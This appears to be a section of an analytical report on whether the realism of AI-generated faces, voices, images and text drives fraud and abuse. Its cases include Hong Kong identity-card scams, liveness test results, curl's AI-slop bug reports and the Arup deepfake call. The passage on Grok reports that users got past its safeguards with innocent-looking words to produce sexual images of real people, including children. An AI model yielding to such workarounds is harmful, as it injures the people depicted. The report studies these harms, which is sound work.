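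A fraudster can attack the selfie step in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster puts something false in front of the camera, such as a printed photo, a tablet screen or a silicone mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds a digital image or video into the data stream in place of the camera's output. Software can sometimes recognise a held-up screen by the frame around it, regardless of how realistic the face looks. An injected video has no such frame, so the software has to check whether the images came from the camera. This is difficult on personal devices, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023).

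### The Hong Kong identity card cases

In August 2023 Hong Kong police broke up a group that had used stolen identity cards and AI face-swapping to apply for loans and bank accounts. It was the first AI face-swapping case the police had detected. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, dates the scheme from September 2022 to July 2023 and puts the sum involved at HK$200,000, or about US$25,500.

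The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group used cards from at least eight people to submit up to 90 loan applications, and that lenders granted four. In at least 20 applications, the group used face-swapping software to imitate the cardholder in the selfie. Only one of those succeeded, for HK$70,000, according to The Star's *HK cops encounter fraud syndicate that used AI generated images* (2023). The other three loans, worth about HK$130,000 in total, must therefore have come from the remaining applications (at most 70). The Standard reports that 54 bank accounts were also opened, but The Star reports only that they were applied for.

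Later retellings made the face swaps sound more successful. Firstpost's *Fake meeting, cloned CFO*, which drew on CNN's coverage in 2024, reported that the group had used deepfakes to deceive facial recognition at least 20 times, but that was the number of attempts.

Two later groups did much better by making the card look like the fraudster instead of making a live face look like the cardholder. AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) reproduces a news report on the first group, which allegedly used at least 21 lost cards to apply for 44 bank accounts and opened 30. The group changed the photo on each card and then submitted a selfie of the scammer. In half of the successful applications, the new photo was an AI blend of the scammer's face and the cardholder's, and in the other half it was simply the scammer's photo.

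Between September 2024 and April 2025, the second group blended its members' faces into the photos on lost identity cards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The group opened 19 accounts from 23 applications (The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*).

| Arrests | Method | Applications | Successes |
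|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Face swapped in the selfie | at least 20 loans | 1 (5%) |
| August 2023 | Stolen cards, no reported face swap | about 70 loans | 3 (4%) |
| April 2025 | Photo on the card changed, real selfie | 44 accounts | 30 (68%) |
| October 2025 | Photo on the card changed, real selfie | 23 accounts | 19 (83%) |

These percentages aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because lenders also consider income and credit history, and some of the 70 applications may not have involved a face check. Still, the 2025 results show how little the groups needed a convincing artificial face. The selfie showed a living person, so the liveness test had nothing to detect, and it matched the card because the group had altered the card to fit. An expert explains in Ma's *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that banks had no photo of the real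 cardholder to check against.

The document check was therefore the deciding step. AI's contribution is hard to estimate because police didn't say how many applications failed with each method. But the first 2025 group opened 15 of its 30 accounts without blending, and ordinary photo editing could presumably have produced the cards used for those. The supply of lost cards may have been the main limit, since the group needed them whichever method it used.

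The Hong Kong government's *LCQ13*, a written answer from June 2026, sets out a plan to start testing a new identity check with banks before the end of 2026. The system would read the chip in the identity card and check the data against Immigration Department records. Altering the printed photo would not change the chip data or the records, so the plan doesn't depend on software getting better at recognising fakes. The same answer reports that the second 2025 group used forged cards for about HK$220,000 of loans and credit cards, while stooge accounts, which real account holders let criminals use, handled more than HK$190 million.

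### How many attacks get through

The international standard for testing presentation attack detection, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates:

- The **attack presentation classification error rate** (APCER) is the share of attacks that the software wrongly accepts as genuine.
- The **bona fide presentation classification error rate** (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it wrongly rejects as attacks.

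The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attempts using a given type of attack that pass the liveness check. A stricter threshold lowers the APCER but raises the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the proportion of genuine attempts that are rejected, so either figure is of little use if the vendor doesn't also report the other.

Ngan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 passive programs on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. When set to reject 1% of genuine images, the best programs caught every printed photo and tablet display whose edges were visible. Every program had higher error rates on closer views without those edges, although the faces were no more lifelike. One type of attack, which NIST didn't disclose, got past the best program 13% of the time. The tests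 didn't cover injection attacks or active liveness checks.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested complete products with volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in the first round, one system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median system missed 2%. The same printed face would therefore have got past one product far more often than another.

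In the 2025 round, only one of 12 passive systems met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that this system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. If attempts were independent, a fraudster with a 1.7% chance of success on each one would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. A bank can reduce that risk by limiting retries.

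Document checks did worse. Five of seven systems accepted too many fake identity documents, and one accepted over 10% of the fakes while rejecting more than 97% of the real ones (Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*). The documents were American, but the Hong Kong groups got past the same kind of check.

False rejections are one reason people still review identity checks. Suppose a bank has 100,000 applicants, 100 of them attackers, and its liveness software performs as Idemia's system did in the 2025 test, accepting 3.3% of attacks and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users. The software will accept about three attackers and reject the other 97, along with nearly 4,800 real customers. If the bank sends all the rejected applications to human reviewers, about one in 50 will be an attack. How convincing the fake looks to a person then matters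 for those 97 attempts, as it does when a fraudster shows a fabricated document directly to staff.

### Where people and programs disagree

Voice authentication gives the clearest evidence that software will accept fakes people would reject. A bank's system turns a recording into a list of numbers, compares it with the customer's stored voiceprint, and accepts the caller if the similarity is high enough. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading verification model that accepted the wrong person only 0.01% of the time in ordinary use. The model accepted clones from all three systems in the test at high rates. The clones' average similarity to the target was above 0.55, while two recordings of the same real person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A clone could therefore pass even if it matched the customer's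 voice slightly less closely than another real recording of the customer would.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on whether two recordings were of the same person. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, 41% of answers were "different", compared with 31% when both recordings were real. The 41% therefore cannot all be attributed to weaknesses in the clones. In the earlier test by Barrington and colleagues, people accepted clones about 80% of the time.

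Tang and Groh ran the same recordings through eleven speech models, and used the pairs of real voices to work out how often listeners answer "same" at each level of machine similarity. For all eleven models, listeners accepted synthetic voices with high similarity scores less often than this relationship predicted. A clone could therefore get a high score from the software and still sound like somebody else to many people. The models were public, so a bank's own system might behave differently.

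Accents may cause another mismatch. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues cloned the voices of 20 Mandarin speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard accents. Listeners found the clones of accented speakers less similar to the originals. Five speaker models showed no reliable difference between the two groups once the researchers adjusted for how much each person's own recordings varied. A simple authentication system wouldn't make that adjustment, and without it three of the five models also scored the accented clones as less similar. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a mismatch than its headline result suggests.

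Face matching has a related problem with morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces so that both people can match the same photo. Help Net Security's *New NIST guide explains how to detect morphed images* notes that some morphs have visible flaws, such as uneven skin tone or odd details around the eyes. A matching program may ignore these flaws because it is designed to compare faces, not to detect editing. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading face matchers have become much more accurate over seven years but barely less vulnerable to morphs. A separate detector, one of the best in NIST's tests, would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in 100. People are not a reliable substitute for detectors, as they were less accurate than four automated ones in *Analyzing Human Observer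 Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022).

A fake that convinces people can also fail a software check because of something they can't see. Every camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern in its images. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) made deepfake videos from photos taken with known cameras. The videos passed a liveness program that looked for blinking and eye movements, but failed a noise pattern test. The researchers wrote the liveness program themselves, so its failure isn't evidence about commercial products.

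Timing can also help reveal an attack. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) ran 108 live sessions in which genuine users and face-swap attackers had to perform random gestures, and the attacks took longer to pass the software's checks. A viewer who saw only the finished video would probably miss the delay. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes using phone sensor data recorded while the user takes the selfie, which doesn't appear in the image. So far, this method has been tested only against controlled stand-ins for real injection attacks.

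### Whether this is still realism

A clone that voice software accepts could fairly be called realistic to a machine. Resemblance clearly matters to these checks, since a random voice would almost always fail. Human ratings also give some indication of how the software will judge a clone. The best model in Tang and Groh's benchmark had a correlation of 0.66 with listeners' judgments, so a listening test might rank clones in roughly the same order as the software would.

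How real a voice clone sounds doesn't determine whether it passes a bank's identity check. A clone that scores 0.55 will pass if the bank's threshold is 0.5 and fail if it is 0.6, although it sounds the same in both cases. Results also vary between programs. When Ngan and colleagues combined the scores of four good detectors, the combination beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack, which suggests that each one caught some fakes that others missed. To find out whether a model's output passes a bank's identity check, an evaluator therefore has to run it through that check at the bank's threshold.

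### Vendor figures and police figures

Most published figures on how often these attacks occur come from companies that sell identity checks. One of these companies, Entrust, publishes fraud shares that Wu and colleagues treat as a description of its own customers over a particular period, not as an estimate of how common such fraud is in general. A vendor can record more deepfakes because it gained customers in a risky industry or improved its detector, even if fraudsters are no more active.

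The legislator whose question the Hong Kong government answered in 2024 cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in a year. Police received three deepfake cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. According to the Hong Kong government, they also counted three in all of 2024, which they described as impersonations of executives and investment scams.

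Police figures are probably too low. A single case can cover many attempts, as the 2023 one did, and a bank that blocks a fake selfie may have no reason to report it. The 2024 count also doesn't appear to include the group that began altering lost identity cards that September. Police didn't arrest its members until October 2025.

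## Flooded review queues: harm without deception

When a bank sends every application its software rejects to human reviewers, most of the applicants are honest, and the money spent reviewing them is a side effect of stopping fraud. In other settings, the main harm is the loss of reviewers' time. If anyone can send text to a small group of experts who feel obliged to read it, the experts can reject every false submission and still have no time left for their other work.

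### What false reports cost curl

curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers almost everywhere. Daniel Stenberg has led the project for nearly thirty years. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, or about $1,100 each.

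*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the work behind those payments. The security team had received about two reports a week that year. Roughly 20% were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless generated reports, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four of the team's seven members reviewed each report, for perhaps half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. Even at half an hour each, the team spent 1.5 to 2 hours per report, or about 29 to 38 hours rejecting 19 reports for every real flaw.

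Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. Eight reports arrived in the week before Stenberg wrote. An average member would have had to look at about four of them, which would have taken two of those three hours.

Obvious AI slop made up only about a fifth of the false reports. People had always sent bad reports, and Stenberg was also seeing more "human slop", some of which he suspected was AI-written too. So we can't say how much AI had added to the burden by then.

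### Fifty hours whatever the verdict

A hypothetical project receives 100 security reports a week, of which 5 are genuine. If an expert needs 30 minutes to check each one, checking takes 50 hours a week whatever the expert concludes, and 47.5 of those hours go to false reports. Generating the false reports takes about an hour and a half if someone spends a minute prompting a chatbot for each.

Writing a technical-looking report by hand might take an hour or two, which would discourage most people from sending dozens of bad ones. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission, from grant proposals to insurance claims, that effort may have filtered in the same way.

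The result changes if false reports become harder to dismiss. With *F* false reports that take *d* minutes each and *G* genuine ones that take *g* minutes, the weekly total in hours is

(*F* × *d* + *G* × *g*) / 60.

Suppose the project's experts have 60 hours a week between them, and a genuine report still takes 30 minutes to check:

| Minutes to dismiss a false report | Hours needed | Reports left unread | Genuine flaws among them |
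|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 97.5 | about 38 | about 2 |

Doubling the time it takes to dismiss each false report adds as much work as receiving another 95 of them. Plausibility can therefore do harm here even though the reviewers reach the right verdict every time, and it can do further harm by delaying the genuine reports queued behind the false ones.

But this kind of plausibility is technical. An expert can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, while a report that describes a real function and attaches a test program may take an hour because someone has to run it. Whether the prose sounds human makes little difference. Length also adds to the work without persuading anyone. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 27 December 2025 that AI was making almost every report much longer than necessary, and he mentioned one of 736 lines.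 To compare models on this harm, an evaluator would need to know how many minutes reviewers spend on each model's output.

Recognising AI text wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the team would have missed real flaws if it had refused everything involving AI. In one December week, it received six reports, of which two were clearly slop and one described a real problem. All three confirmed flaws then awaiting publication had been found with AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December 2025.

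### The end of the bounty and what came next

curl tried milder measures first. Stenberg explained in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, that the project had asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

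In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg announced in January 2026 that curl would stop paying for bug reports, and the payments ended on the 31st. The project said in its notice that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. curl also moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, but soon decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

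The reports then improved, starting in about March 2026, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. By November, made-up reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI. Stenberg reports that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years. Curl brought forward its October release because of one of them, a rare high-severity flaw found with an Anthropic scanning tool, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

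Ending the payments probably discouraged some people who had been submitting reports on the chance of a reward. But it doesn't explain why the remaining reports became accurate or why their number doubled. Better models and tools are a more likely cause of both.

The maintainers were still worse off, because they now had to confirm each flaw, write a fix, work out when the mistake had entered the code and publish an advisory. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner sent on 5 November. The team confirmed 5 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified something to fix. Three more weren't bugs at all, and the last was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. About two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still outstanding.

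These reports aren't misuse, and they make curl's users safer, but the work they create doesn't depend on their seeming human-written. Stenberg finds it generally easy to recognise AI involvement from a report's language, length and detail, so many of these reports would probably fail a test of whether a person wrote them. They still take up more of the team's time than the slop did, because they are usually right. Someone who wanted to exhaust a small team could presumably submit findings that are true but trivial, which are harder to discard in good conscience than invented ones.

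### Public comments: what is counted and what is read

Government consultations have similar queues, but some effects of the submissions depend on their number and others on their content. US agencies generally have to invite comments before they adopt a rule, consider the relevant ones and explain their decision. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they received. A single comment can oblige an agency to respond if it contains new evidence, but repeating a slogan adds no argument, however many copies arrive. The total still matters politically, because journalists report it and elected officials notice it.

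Until September 2026, anyone could inflate that total on regulations.gov, the main US site for comments, without writing more comments. People who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was just over 164,000.

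People could flood a public consultation with fake comments before modern text generators existed. In 2017, the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to a New York attorney general's investigation reported by Arbel (2021). The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, about 49 cents each, and a single student submitted another 7.7 million (Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). The student used ordinary automated software and invented names, so a text generator would have added almost nothing to the count.

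Many of the fakes were also crude. Somebody commented at least ten times as Elvis Presley. Campaigns swapped synonyms in a template, and a sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 6,561 versions, but analysts could group these afterwards. The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two, but that isn't evidence that the fakes worked, because the commission had proposed the repeal itself and the student's 7.7 million comments opposed it.

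Two years later, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss tested whether generated comments would be harder to spot. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, on past comments about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over four days in October 2019, a bot submitted 1,001 generated comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received, and Weiss then withdrew them. When 108 people sorted a sample of comments into human and generated, they were right 49.63% of the time, even after some practice.

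The automated comments outnumbered the public's because the site accepted automated submissions and only 809 other comments arrived. People did no better than chance at telling the two apart, but that doesn't explain the volume. Realism would matter at the next stage, when officials decide which comments to disregard. They can set aside duplicates and obvious fakes, but they have to read a relevant comment in original wording.

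### Twenty thousand emails to an air quality board

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted seven to five to reject a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails against the plan, although its agenda items usually attract a handful of comments. A consultant had organised the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters. Government Technology ran the story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the article notes that nobody has established how the campaign used AI.

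The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine senders would be a response rate of about 4%.

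People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. That may be right, but nearly 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court.

Those emails are fraudulent if the named senders didn't agree to them, even if a person wrote every word. A resident who asks a chatbot to write to the board is taking part honestly. Testing whether the text seems human therefore can't show which emails are fraudulent.

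AI may matter more to the staff who have to read the letters. If 20,000 people sign one form letter, an official can read it once. If software words each letter differently, reading them all at two minutes each takes about 667 hours, even if every letter is obviously generated.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in demand to AI. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most senders seemed to be acting in good faith, and the strain so far was moderate. The researchers couldn't measure how much of the strain AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT was released.

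### Limits on submissions and their cost to honest people

Some people have suggested that curl charge a deposit and return it if the report is sound. If a report has a probability *p* of earning a reward *B*, and the reporter otherwise loses a deposit *D*, sending it pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

With curl's old average reward of $1,100 and a 5% chance of success, the deposit would have to exceed $58 to deter someone who cared only about money. But about 43% of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability, and under a strict rule those people would have lost their deposits despite helping. Stenberg thought a fee would slow the flood of reports but would seem hostile in an open project. Since curl no longer pays rewards, volunteers would now have to risk their own money to help.

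Reputation scores harm honest newcomers more than abusers. HackerOne lowers a user's score after a bad report, but the user can start again with a new account. Accepting reports only from established accounts would prevent this but exclude anyone who had just found their first flaw.

Governments can check identities to limit how many submissions each person makes. A typed name is not enough, since the broadband industry's campaign used real people's names without their consent. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services, but note that extra hurdles tend to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. A limit on the number of submissions also doesn't prevent a single submission from running to thousands of pages. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, recommends verifying that participants are human, while considering privacy and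 accessibility, and holding more hearings in person.

curl tried the bluntest limit of all and accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). The maintainers recovered and got back to improving the software, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. People with genuine findings had to wait until August, and when it ended he couldn't yet say whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. That gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

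Agencies can also use AI to get through the queue. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. This saves reading time, but officials who rely on the tally give weight to volume, which the law doesn't require, and may miss the one comment with new evidence. Software that groups comments by argument would work better, because staff could read each argument once, however many comments repeated it.

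## Frauds and abuses in which realism does matter

curl's maintainers lost time to false reports even when they saw through them. Other schemes fail as soon as the target sees through them, and those are the best cases for judging a model by its realism.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024 fraudsters took HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam*, but then joined a video conference. The other participants looked and sounded like colleagues but were all fakes, which police said the fraudsters had created using past video conferences, Construction Management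 reports.

The call overcame the employee's doubts, and the employee sent the money to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers averaging about $1.7 million each. The employee discovered the fraud only after speaking to head office. Police received a report on 29 January, after the money had gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

This is unusually good evidence that realism matters because it shows how the employee behaved before and after encountering it. The first message already carried the finance chief's authority and included a request for secrecy, which probably served the same purpose as urgency in other frauds by giving the employee a reason not to ask around. The employee was still suspicious, and changed course only after seeing and hearing familiar people.

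The call may have worked partly because people find it harder to question a request when a group of colleagues seems to accept it. Strangers on the screen couldn't have had that effect, so the likenesses mattered either way. We don't know how realistic they had to be, because we have no record of the same call with worse fakes, or of finance staff elsewhere who hung up.

The fraud also depended on weak payment controls. The company made fifteen transfers before a conversation with head office exposed the scheme. The same conversation before the first transfer would almost certainly have prevented the loss, however lifelike the video was.

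Another company lost more without any reported video call. The chief executive of a Singapore-based firm transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the chairman on WhatsApp, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). WhatsApp also carries calls and voice notes, so the scammers may have used more than text.

### Fake executives and fake lawyers

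US prosecutors have charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers in order to steal about $129 million (ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026)). *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes how such a fraud unfolds. Someone in accounts hears a voice like the managing director's describe a confidential deal and say that the firm's lawyers will be in touch. A fake lawyer then calls with the bank details. The reported losses include nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system and about $11.5 million from a British technology company. None of the three has been convicted, and lawyers for one deny the charges.

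Heaton, who writes for a technology consultancy, argues that the fraud succeeded because companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment, not because the fakes were perfect. The second voice was there to stop anyone from checking. Realism still matters a good deal on this account, because a company that accepts a convincing voice as authorisation may still reject an unconvincing one. Wu and colleagues mention a similar scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram, which combined cloned voices of executives with impersonated message threads.

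Fraudsters could collect large sums without cloned voices before today's generators existed. For comparison with these cases, Reddick cites FBI figures showing that victims worldwide reported $43 billion in losses to business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as executives or suppliers by email, between June 2016 and December 2021. At that rate, email fraud cost its victims $129 million about every six days.

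But we can't use the FBI total to estimate how much synthetic voices add to fraud now, because it ends in 2021 and leaves out unreported frauds. Even a newer total would have to separate out the frauds that used synthetic voices, and victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic.

### Cloned voices of relatives

A Hong Kong man lost about $1.27 million after criminals sent him AI-generated voice notes impersonating his father, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*. A son knows his father's voice far better than a voter knows a politician's, so this kind of fraud seems to require a very good clone.

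Most experiments test strangers instead. Barrington and colleagues didn't tell listeners in their identity task that some voices might be AI-generated, which makes the task more like a real call than most realism tests. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker but for only 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything when they accepted clones roughly 80% of the time.

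Acceptance was lower in the test by Tang and Groh, at 59% for clones against 69% for real recordings of the same speaker. Listeners also answered "same" for 26% of recordings of a different person from a similar background, so the acceptance rate for clones was about three-quarters of the way from the rate for a stranger to the rate for the real speaker. Some clones were much more convincing than others. A majority of listeners accepted the clone in 58% of the 400 pairs and rejected it in 26%, with ties in the rest. A fraudster who could pick out the convincing clones would do better than average, but someone who has heard only a few clips of the father would struggle to judge which clones will convince the son.

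Evidence suggests that people who know a speaker judge a clone of their voice more harshly than strangers do. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. The 47 listeners who knew the voices found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings, or at best equally trustworthy. Another 47 who didn't know them tended to rate the clones higher. A test on strangers could therefore favour a model that makes a voice more pleasant, even though a relative would notice that it no longer sounded like the person.

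Rating a clip for trustworthiness is very different from deciding whether to send money. A frightened parent on a bad line can give the voice less attention than a paid listener can. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about its own experiment, in which 22 people did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls. The experiment used generic voices, so its result is more relevant to a scammer posing as a bank employee than to one posing as the listener's son. People fell for callers who claimed to be a grandchild in trouble long before voice cloning existed, often because the caller cried or blamed a cold for sounding different. A cloned voice should make such calls more successful, but experiments haven't measured by how much.

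### Forged notices and payment records

Wu and colleagues reviewed image generators available up to October 2026 and how their output could serve as false evidence. They treat photorealism as only one part of the risk. A flawed image can still cause an expensive mistake if the recipient trusts the sender or the website that displays it.

Some of Wu and colleagues' cases don't involve photorealism in the usual sense. In April 2026, Chinese news outlets examined a false poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company was dissolving. Such a forgery needs legible text, the right layout and wording that fits the institution. So does a fake invoice or payment record, which works best alongside a supplier's hacked email account. Wu and colleagues found advice on invoice fraud that describes this method, but the advice did not link any documented case to a particular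 image model.

These properties resemble realism, since a garbled seal would reveal the forgery. But a test that asks people to tell generated faces from photographs would not measure them, nor would it measure a model's ability to keep details consistent across several images. Google's Nano Banana Pro can accept 14 reference images and keep five characters consistent, so a forger could make a set of pictures that seem to confirm one another, much as the fake colleagues did at Arup.

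Public reports can't show whether more realistic generators have led to more fraud. Wu and colleagues state that their review can't estimate undetected private abuse or how common misuse is in the population, and that reports of hoaxes rarely confirm which model made the image. The identity-checking company Entrust reported that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected in the year to August 2024, but that figure doesn't separate AI-generated forgeries from those made with ordinary editing.

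### Crude political fakes

Political deception often needs no generator. In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words, and people watched it millions of times on Facebook. Putting a false caption on real footage from another year or war is even easier. People who already dislike a politician may need little convincing, and others may share a clip without caring whether it is true. If crude material works this well, a more realistic generator would seem to add little.

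A crude edit needs suitable footage to start from, and a journalist who finds the original can show exactly what changed. A generator can depict an event for which no footage exists. In 2026, for example, people circulated a fabricated photograph of Donald Trump kissing an aide and another of a senator in hospital. Pictures like these have no original to find, and they might persuade people who would have dismissed an obvious edit. The crudely edited Pelosi video drew millions of views, but that doesn't establish that millions of people believed it.

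The reply shows that generators can fabricate things that editors can't, but not that each improvement in realism deceives more voters. Barrington and colleagues cite a study in which people distinguished fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, so newer fakes could still become more convincing. Checking doesn't always depend on how a picture looks, though. Google's watermark detector helped expose the hospital photograph, and would have worked just as well on a flawless image.

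Labeling a video as synthetic may not make it harmless. Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post was labeled as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues use the case to distinguish a video's origin from the truth of its claim. The case is weaker evidence about whether viewers were deceived, since we can't tell from the detention how many ignored the label and believed the bridge had fallen.

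### Sexual images made without consent

A sexual image made without someone's consent can harm that person even if every viewer knows it is fake. It can humiliate them as long as they are recognisable, and its maker may want them to know it is fake.

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Some got around its safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss". News reports put the total at about 1.8 million images between 29 December and 8 January, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated both companies under the country's privacy law, and the resulting findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and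 X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), take no position on the exact number.

The commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had not obtained valid consent, and that an image of an identifiable person is personal information whether or not the scene is real. Both companies disagreed and argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated.

Many of these images were unlikely to deceive the people who first saw them. Users requested them from the @Grok account in public threads, and the account posted them there as replies, so readers could see their source. The commissioner still found a real risk of significant harm, including psychological injury, lost jobs and sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim pays or complies.

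Realism probably makes some of these harms worse. An employer who believes that an image is a photograph may treat the victim differently from one who knows it is fake, and a blackmailer has a stronger threat if the victim expects others to believe the image is real. Copies can also spread without the thread that reveals their origin. Humiliation may not increase with each improvement in skin or lighting, however. The commissioner didn't compare the effects of more and less realistic images, so the argument that realism worsens these harms is plausible but not supported by measurements.

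The timing suggests that ease of use was a major cause of the surge. In July 2025, xAI introduced a model that better preserved a person's facial likeness. The reported surge came five months later, in the days after X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including other people's. The better likeness may have been necessary, and earlier abuse may have attracted less attention, but the dates don't suggest that likeness alone caused the surge.

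### A threshold or a quantity

These cases are consistent with two accounts of how realism contributes to harm. There could be a threshold at which a fake becomes convincing enough to work, after which more realism adds no further harm. Or every improvement in realism could add some harm.

Both can be true of the same fraud. Suppose each target has a personal threshold and accepts any fake at least that realistic. Let *F*(*q*) be the share of targets who accept a fake of quality *q*. If fraudsters contact *N* people, a share *v* of those who accept the fake check with someone before paying, the check always exposes the fraud, and each victim loses *L*, the total loss is

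*N* × *F*(*q*) × (1 − *v*) × *L*.

Each person is fooled only by fakes above a certain level of realism. That level varies from person to person, so total losses rise gradually with realism, *q*, until almost everyone who could be fooled already is.

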